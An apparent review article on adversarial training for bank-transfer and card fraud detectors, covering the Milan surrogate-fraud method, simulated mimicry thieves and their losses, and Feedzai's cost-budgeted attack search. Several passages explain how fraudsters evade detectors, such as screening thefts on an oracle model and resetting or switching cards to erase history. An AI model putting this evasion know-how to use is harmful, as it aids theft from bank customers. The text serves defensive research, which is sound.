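A thief who succeeds once will probably try again, and by then the victim's history already includes a transfer to his account. The bank therefore also makes surrogates for repeat thefts. At the first update, all N surrogates are first thefts. At each later update, a set share of the N are repeats. The bank picks customers it has never used before for the first thefts, and customers who already have a surrogate in their history for the repeats.

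For a repeat theft, each of the six fields either keeps its value from the last surrogate against that customer or gets a new random one, with equal probability. This imitates a thief who sometimes changes his account or connection between thefts. The amount and time come from the newly picked transfer, as before.

Suppose the customer in the invented case makes no more payments until 5 November, when she sends her landlord €900. At the next update, the bank picks this transfer and turns it into a repeat theft. By chance, it keeps the Spanish account from the first surrogate and draws a new internet address.

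When a bank computes derived features, it normally leaves known frauds out of a customer's history because they don't reflect her habits. If it did so here, the Spanish account would look new again and the record would be just another first theft. So the bank temporarily labels the earlier surrogate as legitimate and puts it in her history in place of the original payment to the supplier. The Spanish account then has one earlier payment, of €3,100, made 12 days before, as it would if a detector had missed the first theft.

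As the team describes it, the procedure avoids contradictions among the derived features but can create them among the raw fields, because it decides separately for each field whether to keep the old value. For example, a full account number begins with its country code, so an account can't move from Spain to Italy. But a quarter of repeat surrogates will keep the old account and redraw the country, and these will describe an impossible account unless the draw happens to return the same country.

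The amounts in repeat surrogates also don't rise steadily, whereas the simulated thief tries to take more each time, with planned increases of 75%, 125% or 175% depending on his strategy, up to a limit. In the invented case, the amount stolen falls from €3,100 to €900. Paladini and colleagues left out the upward trend because they didn't want to build their own attacker's rules into the defence. They later judged the repeat surrogates too general, and suggested making more of them over time or requiring each to be larger than the last one against the same customer.

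### The edit changes the correct label

In image classification, a slightly altered picture of a 7 is still a 7, so the developer keeps the original label. Editing a transfer changes who receives the money and turns a legitimate payment into a theft, so the label has to change too. No investigator needs to confirm the new label, because the bank created the fraudulent version itself.

This makes the training do nearly the opposite of what it does for images. Goodfellow and colleagues' network reacted too strongly to changes that don't matter, so they trained it to give the same answer for a clean image and its altered version. The Milan bank's detector reacts too weakly to a change of beneficiary and connection, so the bank trains it to give different answers for two transfers with the same amount and time.

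The surrogate isn't a standard adversarial example either. The NIST definition requires the altered input to stay close to the original, but here a single edit cut the sum paid to the beneficiary's account from €6,000 to zero. A list of fields, rather than a perturbation budget ε, limits the attack, and the customer's pattern of amounts and times is what stays close to the original. The bank therefore can't claim protection against every change up to a certain size and can only simulate attacks and count the losses. Paladini and colleagues leave formal guarantees to future work.

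Changing the label also creates a problem, because customers do sometimes pay a new person from a new connection. The customer in the example might rent a holiday flat in Spain and pay for it from a friend's house, and that payment could have the same derived features as the surrogate fraud. A detector can't separate two records with identical features, so it learns a score that reflects how common each label is among such records.

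Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 training records look like this and five of them are frauds. The detector learns to score such records at about 0.05. The bank then adds 20 surrogates that look the same, made from payments to familiar beneficiaries. Now 25 of the 120 records are frauds, and the score rises to about 0.21. If the bank flags everything above 0.1, it will now catch thefts of this kind but also flag all the legitimate payments that resemble them. The method itself therefore causes part of the increase in false positives reported in the next section.

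The filter in step 5 makes this more likely. It keeps the surrogates that the detector classified as legitimate, and many of these will lie where real legitimate payments are common. Surrogates from these areas are the most useful for training the detector to catch frauds it misses, but they also put the largest number of legitimate payments at risk of being misclassified.

### Random edits instead of gradients

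The bank needs only the detector's verdict on each edited transfer, not a gradient, so the procedure works with any kind of model. The Milan team applied it to six detectors. Five were logistic regression, a neural network, a random forest, XGBoost and a support vector machine, which separates frauds from legitimate payments with a boundary in the space of features. The sixth combines the random forest with an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input and can help find unusual records. The team's support vector machine doesn't give probabilities, which would rule out an attack that relies on scores, but step 5 doesn't need them.

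By randomly editing the raw fields, the bank also avoids having to work backwards from derived features to a possible series of payments. Paladini and colleagues note that working backwards is hard for both the defender and the attacker.

Random edits may be useful in surrogate frauds, even though training on random noise did little for the digit networks of Goodfellow and colleagues. A surrogate fraud changes a few fields completely, and all the features that depend on them change together, so the edits don't cancel out as the noise did. The bank also keeps only the edits that fooled its detector, whereas the noisy digits were all used in training, whether or not they fooled the network.

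The search still finds weaknesses only by chance. Mądry and colleagues describe a defender who trains against the most damaging change the attacker could make, whereas the Milan bank trains against a random sample of changes that work, without searching for the combination of amount, hour and country that the detector handles worst. A thief with a good oracle can search for that combination, and might find one that none of the surrogates resembles.

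### Why the surrogate replaces the original

The Politecnico di Milano method replaces the original transfer with a surrogate fraud, whereas Goodfellow and colleagues trained on both the clean image and the altered one. Paladini and colleagues don't explicitly say why they replace records instead of adding new ones, but the derived features suggest a reason.

If the bank kept both records, the customer in the example would have sent €3,100 twice in the same second. The extra payment would also distort later calculations. For the repeat theft of 5 November, the sum of her payments over the previous 30 days is €6,800: €3,100 to the supplier on 13 October, €600 to the garage, and the first surrogate of €3,100. If the original transfer of 24 October stayed in the history, the sum would be €9,900. A detector trained on many such records could learn to recognise double payments, which only the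 editing procedure produces.

Replacement has its own drawback, because the crime that the surrogates represent adds a payment instead of replacing one. A thief with stolen credentials makes an extra payment, and the customer still pays her supplier. Her real 30-day sum after such a theft would be close to the €9,900 that replacement avoids, although the two payments would happen at different times. In a replaced record, the extra spending is missing. Replacement would better match malware that redirects a payment, which leaves only one transfer, but the surrogates don't imitate that crime. The missing spending probably makes surrogates harder to detect than real thefts. Training on them would then make the detector rely more on the beneficiary and connection, and less on sudden increases in spending.

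Each replacement also removes a legitimate example from the training data, but the total is small. In the tests against the simulated attack, the team set the share of surrogates at 10% for XGBoost, 20% for the neural network and the combined detector, 30% for the random forest, 40% for logistic regression and 50% for the support vector machine. These appear to be shares of the frauds in the training data, since the team describes the 50% setting as half regular frauds and half artificial ones. The period used to build the detectors contains roughly 306,000 transfers, including about 3,100 frauds if frauds were spread evenly over time. If the percentages are shares of the frauds, the bank replaces between about 350 and 3,100 legitimate transfers, or at most around 1% of them.

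Replacing the real transfer removes a direct comparison from the training data. If the detector trained on both records, it would have a legitimate and a fraudulent transfer that match in amount and time, and would have to use the beneficiary and connection to tell them apart. After replacement, it has to learn this distinction from other people's payments and the customer's remaining ones. Methods that add records, covered in a later section, keep both transfers.

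Replacement would also be harder in some card systems. *FRAUD-RLA* (2025) describes detectors that compute features from both the payment terminal's history and the customer's. Moving one payment to a different terminal would then change both terminals' histories, and so the features of everyone who later paid at either one. The Milan detectors group only the customer's own payments, so an edit doesn't affect other customers' features.

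### What the bank has to trust and know

The method needs training data that contain no adversarial frauds before the attack begins. Paladini and colleagues call this realistic because a bank can have experts inspect its records. Experts inspected the 470,950 transfers behind the main dataset. But routine checks cover only flagged transfers, so a bank would need a special inspection to confirm that its data are clean, and the detector would learn to treat any theft the inspection missed as normal.

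The assumption covers only the starting data. Step 2 picks from recent transfers, which may include thefts the detector has accepted once an attack is under way. Picking one of these for editing does little harm, because the edited version gets the correct label. Missed thefts that stay in a victim's history do more damage, because they make the thief's account look familiar whenever the bank recomputes that victim's derived features.

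Excluding customers with too little history may leave another gap. The main dataset has about eight transfers per customer over roughly five months, so a minimum of three could leave out many people. The detector can still protect them, because one model serves all customers, but none of the surrogates represents a theft from an account with very few payments.

The bank must also know the general form of the attack, in which the thief chooses the number, amounts and times of his transfers to match the victim's habits. The bank doesn't know which oracle he uses, how greedy he is or how much he has learned about the detector. Paladini and colleagues kept the amounts and times of the original transfers partly to respect this limit on the bank's knowledge.

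Even so, the surrogates closely resemble the attack in the team's experiments. Like the bank, the simulated thief gives random values to the fields he can't copy and chooses amounts that suit the victim. The methods differ slightly. For example, the thief uses an Italian account half the time, while the bank follows the frequencies in its data. But the same researchers designed both the attack and the surrogates, whereas a real bank would have to work out the general form of the attack from the frauds it has already caught.

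## What the surrogate frauds protected against in the Milan experiments

Paladini and colleagues measured their defence by the money it saved. They simulated a thief who steals from the same bank customers for two months, and compared how much he stole when the detectors were trained with and without surrogate frauds. On average across the thief's strategies, the surrogates reduced losses for every detector and every level of the thief's knowledge, by anywhere from 6% to 100%. They also made the detectors flag more legitimate transfers.

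### The simulated thief

The attack builds on two earlier papers by overlapping teams. In *Security evaluation of a banking fraud analysis system* (2018), Carminati, Polino and colleagues built a tool for mimicry attacks, in which a fraudster disguises his thefts to avoid detection, and tested it on data from one of the largest Italian banks. In *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems* (2020), Carminati, Santini and colleagues gave the fraudster an oracle, a model of his own, and he submits only the thefts it classifies as legitimate. Between 60% and 100% of the submitted thefts evaded detection, depending on the bank's detector. Paladini and colleagues added the retraining, so their fraudster returns after each update of the detector and tries to steal more.

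The experiments used transfers that customers of one Italian bank made between October 2014 and February 2015. The team added frauds to 470,950 legitimate transfers until about 1% of the records, or roughly 4,850, were fraudulent. At most 627 of these frauds were real. The team generated the rest with a procedure that banking experts had validated. It imitates both theft with stolen credentials and malware that redirects payments. The last two months, with about 170,000 transfers, were the test period.

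In each simulation, the thief attacks thirty randomly chosen customers with different spending levels. If the detector flags a theft, the bank freezes the account and the thief gets nothing more from that customer. If the detector accepts the theft, the bank trains on it as a legitimate payment at the next update.

A greedy thief raises the amounts quickly, a conservative one raises them slowly but adds more transfers, and a medium one falls in between. The team combined these strategies with three levels of knowledge, six detectors and two retraining schedules, and ran each combination three times. A thief with limited knowledge (black-box or grey-box) uses an XGBoost oracle trained on the same bank's transfers from 2012 and 2013, while one with full knowledge (white-box) uses an exact copy of the detector.

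Without the defence, the thief did well even when he knew little. His oracle rejected about nine in ten of the thefts he made up, but between 49% and 83% of those he submitted got through, depending on the detector and his strategy. The bank eventually flagged a theft for between 53% and 91% of the victims, often after he had taken large sums. Total losses ranged from €42,000 to €388,000. When he had an exact copy of the detector, he evaded the bank every time, and in the worst case took €1.03 million from thirty customers.

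A grey-box attacker had no consistent advantage over a black-box one. Carminati and colleagues had found the same in 2020, when extra knowledge made little difference to their attacks unless it was complete.

### How much less he stole

The table gives the average amount stolen before and after the bank added surrogate frauds. Each figure is an average across the three strategies, with retraining every two weeks.

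| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | €187,000 → €1,300 (−99.3%) | €158,000 → €0 (−100%) | €424,000 → €102,000 (−75.9%) |
| Random forest | €55,000 → €3,800 (−93.0%) | €81,000 → €14,000 (−82.8%) | €294,000 → €89,000 (−69.7%) |
| Support vector machine | €291,000 → €25,000 (−91.4%) | €251,000 → €36,000 (−85.6%) | €920,000 → €247,000 (−73.2%) |
| Logistic regression | €256,000 → €63,000 (−75.5%) | €316,000 → €87,000 (−72.4%) | €673,000 → €295,000 (−56.2%) |
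| Neural network | €267,000 → €114,000 (−57.3%) | €276,000 → €97,000 (−64.8%) | €502,000 → €326,000 (−34.9%) |
| Random forest with autoencoder | €53,000 → €49,000 (−6.3%) | €57,000 → €25,000 (−55.6%) | €274,000 → €207,000 (−24.4%) |

XGBoost improved most. Its nine black-box simulations had a total of 270 victims. Without surrogates, the bank never flagged a theft from 77 of them, and adding surrogates reduced that number to four. The median time to detect a theft also fell, from about 11 days to 3.

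The neural network also improved, but it had the largest losses of the six models at every level of thief knowledge. A thief with limited knowledge still took about €100,000, and for about one in six of his victims, the bank never flagged a theft.

The combination of random forest and autoencoder, which Paladini and colleagues call the active learning model, benefited least from the surrogate frauds. In the black-box setting, its losses fell by 13% against the greedy thief and 34% against the medium one, but rose by 31.89% against the conservative thief, from €46,622 to €61,491. The introduction to their paper gives 31.89% as the smallest reduction, but the tables and the discussion of the results show an increase. With weekly retraining, the surrogates increased this detector's losses by as much as 38.7%.

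The autoencoder is probably the main reason for the combined detector's poor result. It learns what payments look like without using their labels, so it can't learn from a surrogate's label that the record is a fraud. The combined detector's small initial black-box loss doesn't explain the result, because the plain random forest started with almost the same loss and cut it by 93%. The two detectors use the same forest and features, although the combined one trained on a smaller share of surrogates.

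### How much could be chance

Each simulation chooses its victims at random, and a thief who happens to get wealthy customers will steal more regardless of the detector. Three runs may not be enough to average out these differences.

The team's tests of another defence show roughly how much the totals vary. Paladini and colleagues tried two anomaly detectors, which search the training data for unusual records that might be poisoned. One used an autoencoder, and the other measured each record's distance from a small random sample of the others. The team expected little from either, because the thief's transfers resemble ordinary ones. Average losses were higher than with no defence in 18 of the 36 comparisons and lower in the other 18, with changes between −32% and +46%. They attribute these swings to the choice of victims.

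If chance can produce swings of that size, it could also explain three of the 18 reductions in the table: the combined detector's 6% and 24%, and the neural network's 35% in the white-box setting. Chance is unlikely to explain the other 15, which are all above 55%.

### Comparison with gradient-sign training

Paladini and colleagues also trained the neural network on gradient-sign examples, following Goodfellow and colleagues. The changes in the amount stolen, compared with the ordinary neural network, were:

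| Training data | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| With gradient-sign examples | +13.2% | −3.9% | −5.8% |
| With surrogate frauds | −57.3% | −64.8% | −34.9% |

All three results for gradient-sign training are small enough to be chance, so the method made no clear difference in either direction.

The training examples plausibly explain the gap. Gradient-sign training teaches the network to recognise frauds that closely resemble known ones, and to keep accepting legitimate payments after small changes. In a mimicry theft, the amount and timing suit the customer, but the beneficiary and connection are completely new. Small changes to a typical fraud don't produce that combination, but every surrogate fraud for a first theft contains something like it.

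Paladini and colleagues suggest a similar reason, that the thief's transfers differ from ordinary ones in other directions than gradient-sign examples do.

The comparison isn't quite fair to gradient-sign training, because the team also used its knowledge of which fields the thief would change to make the surrogates, and gradient-sign training didn't use that knowledge. A closer comparison would have limited the gradient-sign steps to what a thief can change and then recalculated the derived features, much as Zeng and colleagues later did for loans. The test shows that generic adversarial training failed against this attack, but it can't separate the benefit of editing raw fields from the benefit of knowing roughly what the attack would look like.

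### When the thief has a copy of the detector

In the white-box setting, the bank never detected a theft, with or without surrogates, because the thief tries every theft on an exact copy of the detector and submits only those the copy accepts. The defence can only reduce the number or size of the thefts that get through.

Training with surrogate frauds reduced the number of successful thefts more than their average size. Paladini and colleagues report successful thefts as a share of all transfers, which works out to about 176 per simulation with the ordinary XGBoost detector and 43 with the one trained on surrogates. The average theft was about €2,400 in both cases. The number of thefts also fell more than their average size for the other five detectors.

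The surrogates' design may explain this. Lowering the amount after each rejection works well against a detector that mainly flags large amounts. But the surrogates keep the customer's usual amount and change the beneficiary and connection, so a detector trained on them should be more likely to flag a transfer regardless of its size. In one simulation with XGBoost, the thief had a perfect copy of the detector and still found no theft that it would accept.

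The thief's failed attempts are a less reliable measure. The copy of XGBoost accepted about 5% of the thefts he made up, both before and after the defence, while the share accepted by the copy of the random forest rose from 2.4% to 4.6%. These rates can hold steady or rise while losses fall because the mix of attempted thefts changes. Once the defence has blocked the thief from most customers, more of his attempts are repeat thefts from the few he has already robbed, and these pass more easily. Paladini and colleagues give this explanation for a similar rise in the black-box and grey-box settings.

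### First thefts and repeat thefts

The surrogates worked much better against a thief's first attempt than against his later ones. For instance, with the surrogates, a greedy grey-box thief stole 68% less from customers protected by the support vector machine, but his weekly takings grew by an average of 256%, compared with 83% without them.

Part of that growth arises because the thief plans to raise the amounts, and takings that start near zero can triple and still be small. But a repeat theft to the same account is also harder to recognise, because 12 of the 20 features that all six detectors share summarise the customer's earlier payments to that account. The team judged its surrogates for repeat thefts too general to make up for this.

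Accepted thefts could also help the thief by changing the model. The experiments don't separate this poisoning from the effect of the victim's altered history, but they suggest that the poisoning was weak. Even without the defence, successful thefts never made up more than about 0.04% of the transfers. Retraining every week instead of every two weeks gives the mislabelled thefts more chances to affect the model, but it made no substantial difference to most results. The exception was the neural network, from which a white-box thief took between €729,000 and €914,000 with weekly retraining, compared with €461,000 to €555,000 with retraining every two weeks.

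These results mostly fit Lunghi and colleagues' view that fraudsters would struggle to inject enough transactions to change a bank's model. A simulation in which the detector never retrained, or retrained only on correctly labelled transfers, would have tested this more directly. Either way, the bank saves most by stopping the first theft, because that protects both the customer's history and the training data.

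### The cost in false alarms

Paladini and colleagues tried surrogate shares of up to 50% to decide how many to use. The percentage most likely refers to the frauds in the training data, not to all records. Using more surrogates didn't always help.

The logistic regression and the support vector machine kept missing fewer of the thief's transfers as the share of surrogate frauds rose to 50%. The other detectors did best at shares up to about 30%, then got worse. On ordinary data, the detectors generally still caught regular frauds, except for the support vector machine and the combined detector, which caught fewer. The main drawback was more false positives. The neural network was affected most, and its performance on ordinary data dropped sharply once the share passed 20%.

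The team then chose a share of surrogates for each detector that worked well against the attack without more than doubling the false positives. With these settings, false positives rose by between 13.37% and 82.72% in relative terms, depending on the detector. The ordinary XGBoost detector flags 5.03% of legitimate transfers, so increases in this range would bring its rate to between 5.7% and 9.2%, adding 6,700 to 41,600 false alarms per million legitimate transfers. XGBoost needed the smallest share of surrogates, 10%, so its increase was probably towards the lower end.

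The two-month test period contains about 168,000 legitimate transfers, so the same range of increases would mean between 1,100 and 7,000 extra false alarms. In the black-box setting, the surrogates saved a bank using XGBoost about €185,000, or roughly €26 to €164 per extra alarm. The defence saves money overall if each extra alarm costs less than that in investigators' time and annoyed customers.

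This assumes that somebody carries out such an attack in those two months. It also depends on the size of the bank, because false alarms grow with the number of transfers, while the savings grow with the number of thieves. If a bank had a million legitimate transfers over the same period and still faced one thief with thirty victims, it would save only €4 to €28 per extra alarm. Lunghi and colleagues warn that the online economy could suffer if fraud becomes too common or if the precautions against it make paying too cumbersome.

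The false alarms also raise the possibility that the surrogates work simply by making the detector more suspicious. Among the six detectors without the defence, those with more false positives lost less money:

| Detector, without surrogates | Legitimate transfers flagged | Stolen, black-box |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 4.4% | €291,000 |
| Neural network | 4.6% | €267,000 |
| Logistic regression | 4.9% | €256,000 |
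| XGBoost | 5.0% | €187,000 |
| Random forest | 7.3% | €55,000 |
| Random forest with autoencoder | 9.4% | €53,000 |

Six detectors are too few to prove a rule, but they rank in the same order in both columns. A bank could flag more transfers without any surrogates by lowering the score at which it raises an alert. Paladini and colleagues didn't test this. A useful comparison would have been an ordinary XGBoost detector set to flag as many legitimate transfers as the one trained with surrogates.

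The team's figures suggest that flagging more transfers doesn't fully explain the protection. If its false-positive rate rose by the largest increase the team observed for any detector, XGBoost with surrogates would flag 9.2% of legitimate transfers, slightly fewer than the combined detector flags without surrogates. Yet XGBoost with surrogates lost €1,300 in the black-box setting, while the combined detector lost €53,000. The surrogates seem to have directed the extra flagging at the right transfers, though the comparison is imperfect because the two detectors are different kinds of model.

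### How far the results carry over to a real bank

Paladini and colleagues designed both the attack and the defence, and tuned the defence on the attack. They chose the share of surrogates by how well each detector caught thefts from the earlier white-box simulations, and checked false positives on the same two-month test period they later used for the final simulations. A bank preparing for its first such attack would have no thefts to tune on unless it simulated the attack too. The large reductions for XGBoost and the random forest probably don't depend on the exact share, but the reported figures are likely to be somewhat optimistic.

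The thief has an advantage in these experiments because he trains his oracle on transfers from the bank he is robbing. Paladini and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't examine what happens when his data come from elsewhere. An oracle trained on another bank's customers would probably imitate the detector less well, and the thief might then steal less with or without the defence.

The frauds are a bigger source of uncertainty, because most of those in the ordinary training data and all the thefts in the simulations are synthetic. The results therefore describe how well a detector recognises thefts that follow written rules. Real thieves may be easier to catch, because they make mistakes, or harder, because they do things that no rule covers.

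The thief never changes his method in response to the defence. In the white-box setting he has a copy of the improved detector, but he uses it only to screen thefts generated by the same rules as before. He still gives random values to the connection and the beneficiary's account, the fields that the detector learned to check from the surrogates. A thief who knew about the surrogates would try to make these fields look familiar, or would switch to redirecting payments from the victim's own computer, which the surrogates don't represent. The 76% reduction for XGBoost in the white-box setting is therefore not a guaranteed minimum, even though the thief in that test knows everything about the detector.

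Paladini and colleagues list attacks designed against the defence as future work. They also suggest estimating how the detector's loss responds to changes in a raw transfer, which would let the thief search for the best theft instead of relying on fixed rules. Researchers elsewhere can't easily repeat the experiments, because banks don't publish their customers' transfers. In 2025, *FRAUD-RLA* still said the literature lacked proper assessments of the risk from fraudsters who adapt.

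*Advancing Fraud Detection Systems Through Online Learning* (Paladini et al.), from the same lead author, describes a defence that depends less on predicting the attack. The bank has a set of detectors and chooses one for each new transaction according to how well each has performed so far. The bank doesn't have to know the thief's method in advance, but it has to find out about some of his thefts before it can tell which detector is missing them. Surrogate frauds can stop even the first theft, provided that the bank has guessed roughly what it will look like.

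## Feedzai's training loop: searching for attacks on card frauds

The thief in the Milan simulations has read his victim's past payments and copies them. Most card thieves probably can't do this. According to earlier research that *FRAUD-RLA* cites, fraudsters seem not to consider a cardholder's habits before their first fraud with a newly stolen card. A surrogate fraud for this kind of crime can start from a payment that a thief has already made. Melo and colleagues take card payments already labelled as fraud, search for changes that would have made each one look safer to the detector, and train on the changed versions. The label stays the same, because a fraud with a different amount or card is still a fraud.

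### Adding trees after each attack

The detector is a set of decision trees built with LightGBM, a software library for gradient boosting. Boosting adds small trees one after another, and each new tree tries to correct the errors of those before it. The developer can therefore continue training at any point by adding more trees. The procedure has six steps:

1. Compute the derived features and train an ordinary detector.
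2. Pick a share of the frauds in the training data.
3. For each one, search for the edits to its raw fields that lower its fraud score most within a fixed budget, and update the derived features to match.
4. Put the edited frauds into the training data in place of the originals.
5. Add trees to the detector, fitted to the new data.
6. Attack every fraud in the validation data, a later period set aside for checking progress. If the detector is still improving against these attacks, return to step 2.

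Boosting gives the edited frauds a strong influence on the new trees. With the usual loss for a yes-or-no label, each new tree fits the gap between the label (1 for fraud) and the current score. A fraud with a score of 0.90 leaves a gap of 0.10. If an edit lowers the score to 0.20, the gap grows to 0.80, and the record has eight times as much influence on the next tree. That tree will raise the scores of payments that resemble the edited fraud, including any legitimate ones.

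*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (2015) had already introduced "adversarial boosting", which trains boosted trees against attacks. On handwritten digits, it made the trees hard to evade without lowering their accuracy. The paper left open whether this would work on every dataset, and on Feedzai's card data the training did reduce performance.

Each batch of new trees changes which edits work, so the team attacks the latest detector in every round. This makes the evaluation more trustworthy than the one in the Twente study of credit scoring, whose altered loans seemed to target an earlier model. The search also never accepts an edit that makes a fraud easier to catch.

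### Carrying an edit through to the derived features

Domain experts had designed about 250 derived features for a production system, and the main difficulty is keeping these consistent with the edited payment. For example, if a card had made nine payments in a week, directly raising its 24-hour count from 5 to 12 would give it more payments in one day than in that whole week.

*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) calls this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Features can be computed from a real object, but there is generally no unique way to turn altered features back into one. Like the Milan group, Melo and colleagues avoid the problem by editing the raw fields and then computing the features from them.

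Some updates need only arithmetic, as when a card's hourly sum falls from 1,200 to 1,150 because the thief cut a payment from 100 to 50. Other edits need more information. The table extends that example with an invented history of eight payments and makes each edit separately:

| Edit | Payments in last hour | Sum | Average | What the update requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 1,200 | 150 | nothing |
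| Amount cut from 100 to 50 | 8 | 1,150 | 144 | arithmetic |
| Payment made 40 minutes later | 5 | 700 | 140 | the times and amounts of the card's other payments |
| Payment made with an unused card | 1 | 100 | 100 | a reset to starting values |

In the third row, three earlier payments totalling 500 have dropped out of the one-hour window. A longer delay could also bring in payments that the cardholder made after the original fraud.

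The team always edits categories and locations first, then the time, then the amount, and finally the card. After each edit, it updates the features that depend on the changed value, including second-stage features such as how far the amount lies from the card's weekly average.

Related fields change together. When the thief switches cards, the new card's details all come from one randomly chosen card in the data, because some combinations are much more common with one issuer than another. Latitude and longitude also change as a pair, drawn from areas with many payments, to avoid implausible locations such as the middle of the ocean.

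Changes to a transaction's time take the most computation. An exact update would mean searching the history again for every edit the attack tries, so Melo and colleagues use two approximations.

For busy groups, such as all payments to a large online shop in the last month, Feedzai uses a lookup table that stores the average value of each feature for every hour in the data. If an attack moves a payment from 14:00 to 17:00, the new monthly count is the table's value for 17:00. One payment more or less hardly affects such a count, so nearly all of the change comes from other customers' payments.

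For sparse histories, such as the payments on one card, an hourly average would give little information, so the team trains regression models, which predict a number instead of a category. It takes real payments, shifts each one in time by several delays, and calculates the resulting features exactly. The models learn to predict those features from the original payment and the length of the delay. The delays range from one minute to one week, earlier or later, and are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale, so about a quarter fall between one and ten minutes and another quarter between ten and a hundred.

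Some features were hard to predict, so Melo and colleagues removed them from the detector after checking that its ordinary performance didn't drop significantly without them.

The estimates could still make the attacks too easy to recognise. A regression model might predict 3.7 payments in the last hour. Since the training edits only frauds, fractional counts would appear only in frauds, and the trees could learn to rely on a signal that real frauds never contain. Rounding would remove the most obvious of these signals. Melo and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but they also ran tests without changing transaction times, which largely avoided the estimates, and found the same general pattern.

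A second gap is that the paper describes no update to the features of later payments. The procedure updates the features of the edited payment, but if the thief used the same card again an hour later, the features of that second fraud should change too. The Milan method at least attempts this for repeat thefts by putting the first surrogate into the customer's history.

### What an attack costs the fraudster

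Gradient-sign attacks limit how far each number can move. Melo and colleagues instead limit how much trouble the fraudster takes. They interviewed fraud experts about the difficulty of each edit and turned the answers into a scale from 0 to 100:

| Edit | Cost | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 3 | connect from a different internet address |
| Geolocation | 4 | appear to pay from somewhere else |
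| Time | up to 18 | pay up to a week earlier or later |
| Amount | up to 26 | change the amount to between 2% and five times the original |
| Card reset | 33 | use a new card number with the same name, issuing network and other card details |
| Card switch | 49 | use a card that differs in every detail (the 33 for a reset plus 16) |

The cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its edits. A card switch includes a reset, so the reset adds no separate cost. An attack that makes every edit in full costs 3 + 4 + 18 + 26 + 49 = 100. Without changes to the time, the maximum is 82.

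The experiments mostly use budgets of 30, 65 and 82. These attacks all leave the time unchanged:

| Attack | Cost | Fits 30 | Fits 65 | Fits 82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New network and location | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| Amount cut to 2%, new location | 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| Amount cut to 2%, new network and location | 33 | no | yes | yes |
| Card reset | 33 | no | yes | yes |
| Card switch, new network and location | 56 | no | yes | yes |
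| Card reset, amount cut to 2%, new network and location | 66 | no | no | yes |
| Card switch, amount cut to 2% | 75 | no | no | yes |
| Card switch, amount cut to 2%, new network and location | 82 | no | no | yes |

A budget of 30 therefore rules out any change of card. A budget of 65 allows every kind of edit except a change of time, but not all of them at full strength. Switching the card and changing the network and location leaves 9 points for changing the amount.

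The formula for the amount determines how much those 9 points can change it. If s is the new amount divided by the old one, an increase uses points in proportion to log(s), and a decrease in proportion to log(1/s). If the largest cut, to 2% of the original amount, uses 26 points, the constant is about 6.6 with natural logarithms. Halving the amount then uses 4.6 points, and 9 points are enough to cut it to about a quarter.

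Melo and colleagues argue that decreasing the amount should be penalized more than increasing it, because both involve risky trial and error but only a decrease reduces the thief's profit. The formula hardly reflects this, since doubling the amount carries the same penalty as halving it if the same constant applies in both directions.

The time formula is stranger because it penalizes small shifts heavily. The cost is proportional to log(|δt| + 1), where δt is the shift in milliseconds. If a week costs 18, a day costs about 16, an hour 13, a minute 10 and a second 6. Waiting a minute takes a real thief almost no effort, but here it would use a third of a budget of 30. The training attacks may therefore contain too few small time shifts.

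A scale of points also can't tell a bank which budget its fraudsters have. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, measure costs in money. They ask whether an attack would pay. If g is what the fraudster gains from a successful attack and c is what the edits cost him, his profit is

u = g − c

and he goes ahead only if u reaches some minimum τ. He can therefore spend up to g − τ on edits. Suppose a replacement card costs €20 and he wants at least €10 in profit. Switching cards is worthwhile for a fraud of €200, where he could spend up to €190, but not for one of €25, where he could spend only €15.

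Melo and colleagues give both frauds the same budget. Kireev and colleagues found that a defence built on equal budgets can make a model less robust against attackers who care about profit. Training with a budget for each record based on its value worked well against both kinds of attacker. A later section covers a game-theoretic use of such costs.

Each approach handles something the other leaves out. Kireev and colleagues chose editable features that don't depend on one another, so they had no derived features to update, and for most of their work they assumed that edits don't change the thief's gain. Melo and colleagues let the thief change the amount, and they update the features that depend on it, but they don't measure the cost of edits in money. In 2026, Zeng and colleagues still used a plain distance for their fraud benchmark and left monetary budgets to future work.

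Overestimating the cost of an edit is worse than underestimating it. Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a model that resists an attacker with low costs will also resist one with higher costs. If the experts set a cost too high, the training may leave out an attack that real fraudsters can carry out. The cost of 33 for a card reset may be too high. Melo and colleagues themselves say that fraudsters often hold several stolen cards, or can generate virtual ones from stolen bank logins. For them, using a new card might be the easiest edit after changing the internet address, but training with a budget of 30 would never include it.

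### Searching without a gradient

Boosted trees have no useful gradient, so the attack has to make edits and measure how the score changes. Melo and colleagues compared three ways of doing this.

Random search makes many independent versions of the same fraud. In each version, every field or group of fields has a small chance of changing to a random new value. The attack succeeds if any of 500 versions gets past the detector. The search never uses the detector's score to guide the next attempt.

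Coordinate descent does use the fraud score. It goes through the fields in random order, tries a range of values for each, and keeps the best one that fits the budget. It stops when a full pass brings no improvement. One version treats the value with the lowest score as the best, while the other chooses the value that lowers the score most per point of cost.

Before each edit, greedy search tries the possible values of every field, then makes the best edit. This takes many more calls to the detector.

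The methods can differ on the same fraud. Suppose a fraud has a score of 0.90 and a budget of 50. Cutting the amount to 2% of the original uses 26 of the budget and lowers the score to 0.80. Halving the amount uses 4.6 and lowers the score to 0.85. A card reset uses 33 and lowers the score to 0.45, which gets the fraud past a detector that flags everything above 0.5.

If coordinate descent happens to reach the amount first and chooses edits by score alone, it makes the large cut. The search is then stuck, because the remaining 24 points are too few for the reset and undoing the cut would raise the score. The cost-efficient version halves the amount instead, which leaves enough points for the reset. Greedy search compares all the edits at the start and chooses the reset first.

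Greedy search beat random search at nearly every budget and became the method used for training. The cost-efficient version of coordinate descent beat the other version at most budgets, but both did worse than random search at every budget except the largest. Random search fooled the detector on between about 20% and 80% of the frauds, depending on the budget. Its success rate rose sharply at budgets of 33 and 49 points, where card resets and card switches become possible. These edits are so effective because they erase the history that the detector would use to recognise a stolen card.

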